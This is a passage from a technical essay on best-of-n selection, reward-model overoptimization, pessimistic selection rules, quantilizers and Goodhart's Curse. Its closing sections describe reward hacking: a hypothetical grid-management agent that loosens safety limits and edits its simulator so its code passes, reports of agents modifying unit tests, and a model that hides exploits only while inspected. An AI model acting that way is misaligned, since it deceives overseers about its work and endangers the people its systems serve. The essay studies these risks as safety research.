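On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and scored 3.3 points higher than the reward model did at its best n. On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. This shows that the penalty carries over to new tasks, but that combining it with an unreliable reward score can be worse than using the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard, caution still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

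Some of the benefit of caution may come from formatting. In one example from Yu, Wu and Block, the answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 was wordy and wrong, and it did not follow the required format. Caution moved it to 996th. In another example, caution moved a short, correct and correctly formatted answer from 976th to first.

More complex versions of the small network predicted the reward model's activations about twice as accurately but selected worse answers, with accuracy on GSM8K peaking at about 80% instead of about 82%. The researchers think this happened because these versions also predicted the activations for unusual text. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network worked much worse, with a best accuracy of 74.9% at n = 512 compared with 81.0%.

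### Pessimism with a guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure how far a rule's expected true reward falls below that of π*, a target policy that gives good answers. Two quantities determine how small this gap can be.

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how much probability the base policy π gives to the target's answers:

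C = average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over the answers y that π* gives

If 5% of the base policy's answers are good and the target policy draws only from those, each becomes 20 times as likely, so C = 20. A smaller C is better. C differs from the coverage described earlier, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

The reward model's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule falls short of the target by at least ε√C/4 in some cases.

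For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper limit on the shortfall is, apart from constants and a logarithm,

C/n + ε√n

The term C/n is the risk of drawing no good answer, and it falls as n grows. The term ε√n is the risk of selecting an overrated answer. In the worst case, all of the reward model's errors are in the top 1/n of the ranking, which is where best-of-n usually picks its answer. These errors can be as large as ε√n without raising the mean squared error above ε².

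With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.04 at n = 20, 0.24 at n = 250 and 1.00 at n = 10,000. Since rewards are at most 1, the formula guarantees nothing at n = 20 or n = 10,000. This means that some reward models with the same average error lead to a decline, not that all do.

Best-of-n falls short of the theoretical limit even with the best choice of n. When ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by the same factor, but the best guarantee for best-of-n falls by a factor of only 100. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that n controls both how many good answers the program finds and how heavily it relies on the reward model.

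Their algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the two roles. A setting β controls how strongly the rule trusts the scores, with smaller values meaning more trust:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (r − t)/β) over these answers is exactly 1.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, (r − t)/β), so answers below the threshold get zero.
4. Calculate the largest weight that any answer could get, M = (highest possible reward − t)/β.
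5. Go through a second set of n answers and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first one accepted.
6. If none is accepted, return one more answer from the base policy.

Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible reward is 1, and β = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. M is 5, so the program accepts an answer scoring 0.6 with probability 20% and one scoring 0.8 with probability 60%.

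Because the weights grow linearly, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as under the base policy, however large n is. An exponential rule with the same β can favor the best possible score over the worst by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The linear rule also needs fewer samples, with the number proportional to 1/β instead of e^(1/β).

With β = ε/√C, InferenceTimePessimism comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. Drawing more samples can't push answer quality below the guaranteed level, though quality can still fall towards it. Developers usually don't know ε or C, so they need to tune β on graded answers.

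Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics, on multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and on MATH. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, in percent. Each cell lists InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Task | OpenAssistant 1.4B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
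| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism improves on best-of-n most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because it uses the best β but a fixed n.

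The theory may explain the small differences. When answers are simply right or wrong, the target policy can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then also nearly optimal. They expect a larger advantage when the true reward is more detailed, such as a grade for the whole proof.

### Best-of-n judged by win rate

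In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block argue that the weakness of best-of-n depends on how one measures success. Expected true reward, one such measure, requires a meaningful numerical scale, but people usually provide only comparisons between answers. Doubling all the proxy rewards also changes ε without changing which answer best-of-n returns.

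Sriraman and Block therefore judge selection rules by their true win rate against the base policy. They measure the reward model's error by e, the share of random response pairs that it orders wrongly. A pair counts as half an error if the responses tie under either the true reward or the reward model, but not both. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for true win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

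The conclusions differ because rare answers with enormous rewards matter less for win rate than for expected reward. If one answer in a million has a hundred times the reward of any other, a rule that misses it can lose a lot of expected reward but very little win rate, because even an outstanding answer can only win its comparison.

Too large an n still leads to reward hacking. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the proxy can overstate the true win rate by up to n·e, where e is the fraction of pairs the reward model orders incorrectly. If the model orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, the overstatement can reach 20 percentage points at n = 100.

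Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant, which is a form of quantilizer. It draws n answers and returns a random one from the n/M with the highest scores, rounded up. With M = 100 and n = 1,000, it picks at random from the top ten. Apart from constants, their limit on its shortfall in win rate is

(cost of making no answer more than M times as likely) + M·e + 1/n

Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks as n grows. In the earlier example of a reward model whose top 0.1% of answers are worthless, this rule with M = 100 has an expected true reward of about 0.90 at n = 1,000 and at any larger n, compared with 0.37 for best-of-1,000. But M has to suit the reward model. With M = 1,000, the rule would almost always pick a worthless answer once n is large.

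Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a much lower win rate than this variant, even with the best β. The support for the variant is theoretical, and they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever a developer can tune n.

### Adapting to each prompt

Hsu and colleagues, at JPMorganChase, argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. Their method, *Best-of-Tails*, chooses a rule between soft best-of-n and pessimism according to the highest scores for each prompt. With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, it picks an answer with probability proportional to

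[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 0.8 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.4 when α is close to 1, 2.8 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

To choose α, the program looks at how the top K scores are spread below the maximum of 1. It computes

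κ = average of log[(1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − score)] over the top K scores

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a constant that sets the midpoint. If the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, then with K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1, κ is 0.82 and α is 1.9. For scores of 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34, κ is 0.05 and α is 1.3.

Hsu and colleagues call the first pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum, whereas elsewhere in this discussion the term means that extreme errors are common. They argue that greedy selection is needed to find the few good answers when high scores are rare, but that it gains little when high scores are common and exposes the result to the reward model's errors.

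Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base policies and four reward models, using up to 1,024 samples. Performance typically declined at large n with best-of-n and soft best-of-n. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak without the later decline. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the pessimistic rule, because their formula for it leaves out the threshold that InferenceTimePessimism subtracts. Without that threshold, low-scoring answers keep some weight and the rule can't become as selective.

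The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable when the scores have several peaks. Correct and incorrect answers often form separate peaks. The scores also can't show whether the top-scoring answers are good. Those answers may all be correct because the problem is easy, or they may all share a feature that the reward model overrates.

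### What the rules cost with a good reward model

| Rule | What to tune | Extra computation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | How to combine scores | One scoring per extra member | Other models as judges |
| Soft best-of-n | Temperature | Almost none | Correct answers |
| Regularized best-of-n | Weight of similarity | One embedding per answer | Another reward model as judge |
| Caution | Weight of the penalty | About one more scoring per answer | Correct answers |
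| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Little, if it reuses the samples | Correct answers |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M | Almost none | Proof |
| Best-of-Tails | λ, κ₀ and K | Almost none | Correct answers |

With a perfect reward model, any rule that doesn't return the highest-scoring answer returns a worse one. How much worse depends on how quality is measured. A random answer from the top 1% has a win rate of 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000. If quality is normally distributed, however, the random answer is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1,000.

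The loss appears to be small when the reward model is good. In Huang and colleagues' table, best-of-8,192 beat InferenceTimePessimism in four of twelve cases, by less than one point each time. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped even with clean labels and larger proxies, so their main drawback is the additional scoring. It is unclear whether the loss is also small for caution, because the main tests used a reward model whose accuracy fell on all three tasks.

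Much of the reported benefit comes from avoiding the decline at large n. A developer can also do this by using graded answers to choose n. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n with the best n mostly matched or beat Huang and colleagues' method in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. In tests with known correct answers, the clearest gain over the reward model at its best n was 5.6 points on BigBench-Hard, which came from using caution's penalty without the reward model. Using the penalty and the reward model together gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, but the gains of 0.8 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BigBench-Hard were within the margin of error.

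## Does selecting among samples differ from argmax in kind or only in degree?

Many arguments about the dangers of optimization concern the argmax, the highest-scoring option of all. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring option among only n samples from the base policy. With unlimited samples, the two differ only in degree, but at any particular n, best-of-n comes with a guarantee that argmax lacks, which is a difference in kind. The value of that guarantee depends on whether the base policy is already optimizing for a high score.

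### With unlimited samples

As n grows, the output of best-of-n approaches the highest-scoring text the base policy can produce. If the reward model gives its top score to a bad answer that the base policy can write, best-of-n will return that answer once n is large enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argues that the top-scoring option will usually be a bad one. He uses the term *edge instantiation* for a solution that meets the letter of a goal but lies at a strange extreme of the possibilities. For example, Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces, because the number of smiles is highest when each one is as small as possible. He credits Stuart Russell with the general point that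 maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features that the score ignores to extreme values.

Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail, because each one excludes one extreme and the maximum moves to another. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the designer then gives it a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

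The translation experiments contain a mild case of this. After researchers banned empty translations, many of the most probable ones were still far too short. But correcting the score for length removed most of the damage, so some flaws have simple fixes.

*Goodhart's Curse*, a page about another of Yudkowsky's terms, gives a statistical version of the argument. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. In the page's example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. A random choice is worth −$5 on average. Choosing the action with the highest estimate leads to a −$20 action about 90% of the time and is worth about −$17 on average.

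With the same numbers, the problem grows with n. Suppose a base policy's actions are split evenly between the two kinds and every draw gets a new estimate.

| n | Average value of the selected action |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$5 |
| 2 | about −$3 |
| 4 | about −$7 |
| 10 | about −$16 |
| Unlimited | −$20 |

Selection helps slightly at n = 2 and does harm at larger n. Best-of-n never becomes a different kind of process as n grows.

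*Goodhart's Curse* also argues that a wide search will find errors in any correction for overestimation. An agent can distrust high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, but then the search favors options whose uncertainty the agent underestimates. The same problem applies to the selection rules in the previous section. A penalty on unfamiliar answers is itself an imperfect measure, so a large enough search should find overrated answers that look familiar.

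None of this proves that the top-scoring option is bad. According to the page, nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from this open question, and the results on calibration curves and heavy-tailed errors described earlier answer a large part of it. With unlimited samples, best-of-n selects whatever the reward model ranks highest, whether it is good or bad.

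### A theorem about large outcome spaces

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The paper gives conditions under which the chosen policy is bad unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information.

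Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. The first follows a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal, so it is useless but fairly harmless. A robot with a random controller, for example, just falls over. The second knows the environment but maximizes a random reward function, which makes it much more dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They assume that the second agent's expected true reward is far lower than the first's, and they define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some threshold V between those two values.

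For the agent to stay above V, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/a) · D(V ‖ v)

Here, a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number v is the average true reward from maximizing the best random reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

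A simplified case explains the factor 1/a. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1/a groups and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy scores highest, so to be safe, the proxy must rank a good outcome first in most groups. Doing this for each group requires separate information.

Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. One human comparison provides at most one bit, and WebGPT's reward model was trained on about 16,000 of them. But the text used to pretrain a reward model also contains a lot of information about what people want.

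For an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure, estimating that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate seems too high, or at least incomplete. The terabytes describe a whole outcome in detail, but D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, about ten bits are enough to identify one.

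The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about the others. Reward models, however, do generalize across outcomes. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information can still be huge in this case, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

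The same paper also contains an argument for limited optimization. Its "Goldilocks' Law" concerns an agent that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the best uninformed policies)

where λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then, for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy and a value of λ with which the agent does better than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't show how to find that λ, or that every proxy has one.

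### What the base policy contributes

The quality of a best-of-n answer depends on both the base policy and the score, while the quality of the argmax depends on the score alone. Suppose a broken reward model gives every text a random score. The argmax over all texts of 100 tokens is then a random string of tokens, but best-of-64 returns an answer that is about as good on average as a single sample from the base policy.

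This also explains why a similar theory, by Aouad and colleagues, predicts no catastrophe. They note that their model of selection is close to that of Marklund and colleagues, but they assume that the base policy's average answer is only as good as the average relevant answer. A proxy with no information therefore does no harm, even when it is maximized. On this point, the assumption of Marklund and colleagues seems closer to the truth for language models, because almost anything the base policy writes is better than a random string.

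### Quantilizers and the cost bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes a score. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Its main advantage is that it limits expected harm, and this limit doesn't depend on the score.

Let π(y) be the probability of action y under the base distribution, and let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. The proof has three steps:

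1. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so picking from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q. All other actions get a probability of zero.
2. No action therefore has a probability above π(y)/q.
3. Multiplying by c(y) and adding up over all actions gives an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost.

If terrible actions are rare under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes them at most 1/q times as often, however wrong their scores are. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are terrible.

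Best-of-n has a matching bound: its expected cost is at most n times the base policy's. The selected answer is one of the n samples, so its cost can't exceed their total cost, which is on average n times the expected cost of a single sample.

A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same bound as best-of-64 and selects answers that score slightly higher on average. No rule with the same cap on probabilities can achieve a higher average score, because the quantilizer already raises the probabilities of the top-scoring answers as far as the cap allows.

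Argmax has no such bound. It always returns the highest-scoring text, even if the base policy would write that text only once in 10^300 attempts.

Policies that multiply each probability by e^(βr), the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, can also fail where best-of-n selection does not. Suppose a base policy is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one harmful sentence to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. Best-of-100 returns ordinary sentences with an average reward of about 99 and returns the harmful one about once in 10,000 times. The exponential policy returns the harmful sentence at least half the time unless β is below about 0.00014, and at that value the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.1. Capping all rewards at 100 would fix this example, but a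 developer has to know where to put the cap.

### When the guarantee runs out

Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million samples and the reward model scores it above everything else. The table shows the probability that best-of-n selects it.

| n | In one decision | At least once in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 64 | 64 in a million | 47% |
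| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

A single decision is still very safe at n = 64, but at n = 1,000,000 the bound of n times the base rate reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

Repeated decisions have the same effect as a larger n. The expected number of disasters is at most the base rate times the total number of samples across all decisions. With a base rate of one in a million, best-of-64 reaches a bound of one expected disaster after 15,625 decisions. Capping n for each decision therefore doesn't limit the total risk from a system that runs continuously. A step-by-step search can make the bound too loose to be useful within a single answer, because each round of selection multiplies it again.

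The bound is also relative to the base policy. Even without selection, a policy with a one-in-a-million disaster rate causes about one disaster per million decisions on average. A developer can't verify such a low rate with a pool of 10,000 answers.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects more generally to quantilizers and other light forms of optimization, because it is unclear how a system that optimizes too little would do better than random choice. In a later comment, its author adds that light optimization weakens the curse without removing it, and would help only if it put a finite limit on how far the result can go wrong.

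Several readers disagreed. One argued that Taylor's quantilizers optimize but are much less exposed to the curse. Another pointed out that someone who helps with a blog post without trying as hard as possible isn't acting at random.

In experiments, light selection clearly improved WebGPT's answers. For any fixed number of samples n or quantile fraction q, the cost bound keeps expected cost finite, provided that the base policy's expected cost is finite. But the limit grows with n, so a developer who keeps increasing n eventually loses its protection.

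### Agents that don't maximize an evaluator

In a series of essays in 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned the assumption behind edge instantiation, which is that a capable agent looks for the plan that some evaluator scores highest, so the evaluator has to be right about every plan the agent could think of. Turner argues that an agent need not work this way. Someone who cares about a friend thinks of a few ways to help and acts on a good one. They don't search for the plan that seems most helpful, because that search could turn up plans that only seem helpful.

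Best-of-n fits this picture only in part. The base policy generates answers without using the reward model, much as the friend thinks of plans by considering what would help, but the last step chooses the answer with the highest score. With a few samples, the chosen answer depends mostly on the base policy. As the number of samples grows into the millions, it comes to depend mostly on the reward model, and Turner's criticism of designs that maximize an evaluator then applies to best-of-n too.

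His argument describes how an agent could work but doesn't show that training produces such agents. A model rewarded during training for high scores from an evaluator may learn to aim at those scores.

### When the base policy already aims at the score

The bound of n times the base rate holds for any base policy, including one that itself searches for ways to exploit the reward model. But the bound offers no protection when the base rate of exploits is high. A small n may then be enough to select an exploit, because the base policy has already done the search.

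For example, an early web search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet" worked reasonably well while people wrote pages without thinking about search engines. Then spammers began filling pages with the word to rank higher and attract visitors. This made the top results bad, even though the ranking rule and the number of results a user looked at hadn't changed.

Computer security has a similar problem. Random inputs might not trigger a flaw in a program in any practical amount of time, yet a skilled attacker can find it by reasoning about the code. So a low probability of failure under random inputs is reassuring only if the inputs are random.

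Yudkowsky argues that an agent that accepts any good enough plan can still produce an extreme result if just one of the processes that suggest plans optimizes strongly for something. In his example, the agent's task is to fill a cauldron, and one of these processes tries to minimize its own use of disk space. If that process suggests flooding the workplace because the plan takes less space to store, a final check that accepts any full cauldron will let the plan through. In best-of-n, the base policy corresponds to the process that suggested the plan.

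### Filtering compared with training

Alignment researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning exploits a flawed score more than filtering does. The case for filtering is that the base policy reflects a correlation in human-written text, where answers that look well reasoned are more likely to be correct. Filtering for good-looking answers therefore tends to find correct ones, while training can strengthen whatever makes answers look good without strengthening what makes them correct.

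Gao and colleagues call this *causal Goodhart*. In their example, length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that learns to write longer answers doesn't necessarily write better ones.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a language model mixes three habits in equal parts. Habit A makes answers both true and persuasive, habit B only true, and habit C only persuasive. Across answers, their strengths a, b and c have means of 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An answer's truth is (a + b)/3 and its persuasiveness is (a + c)/3. The developer can measure only persuasiveness.

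| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Training that keeps only the most persuasive habit | 2.0 | 0 |
| Best-of-64 after this training | 4.3 | 0 |

Best-of-64 and training reach about the same persuasiveness, but selection nearly doubles truth while training eliminates it. In the last row, best-of-64 no longer improves truth because truth and persuasiveness are no longer correlated in the trained model, and selection can use only the correlations that remain in the policy it samples from.

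There are good objections to this example. The model can only change the balance of three fixed habits, while a real model is far more flexible. In theory, a KL penalty would preserve the correlation much as best-of-n does. The example also leaves out the extreme answers that make quality fall under best-of-n. So it shows that training can do more damage than selection at the same score, not that it usually does.

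The example also suggests why developers still train models instead of relying on best-of-n alone. If habit C had an average strength of 5 instead of 2, best-of-n would need around ten billion samples to match the trained model's persuasiveness. Developers often combine the methods by applying best-of-n to a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

### How much do current experiments say about this?

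Gao and colleagues found that their larger base policy didn't exploit the reward models more than the smaller one. They suggest that a larger model may just predict human demonstrations more accurately. If so, its extra ability isn't used to find errors in the reward model, and sampling with a small n is still a weak search.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) warns against assuming that its measured curves will hold for more capable models. It uses the term *adversarial Goodhart* for cases in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy reward model, which Gao et al. thought their models weren't capable enough to do. Once models can do this, the curves "may break down", possibly suddenly.

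Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such behavior in software that manages an electricity grid. A coding agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

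The effect on best-of-n depends on how often a single sample contains such an exploit. The table shows how many samples are needed for at least an even chance of including one. If the exploit always gets the highest score, best-of-n returns it whenever a sample contains it.

| Share of single samples that exploit the scorer | Samples for an even chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 |
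| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 3 in 10 | 2 |

Best-of-64 is very different from argmax for the first of these policies. For the last, even best-of-2 will often return an exploit, and lowering n offers little protection because nearly a third of the policy's samples are bad.

A developer can estimate the share of samples that exploit the reward model by inspecting individual samples before applying any selection, using a check that the base policy can't influence. The estimate is useful only if the model behaves the same way during inspection as in use. If the model can detect inspection and avoids exploits only then, the estimate will be too low, and so will any limit calculated from it.
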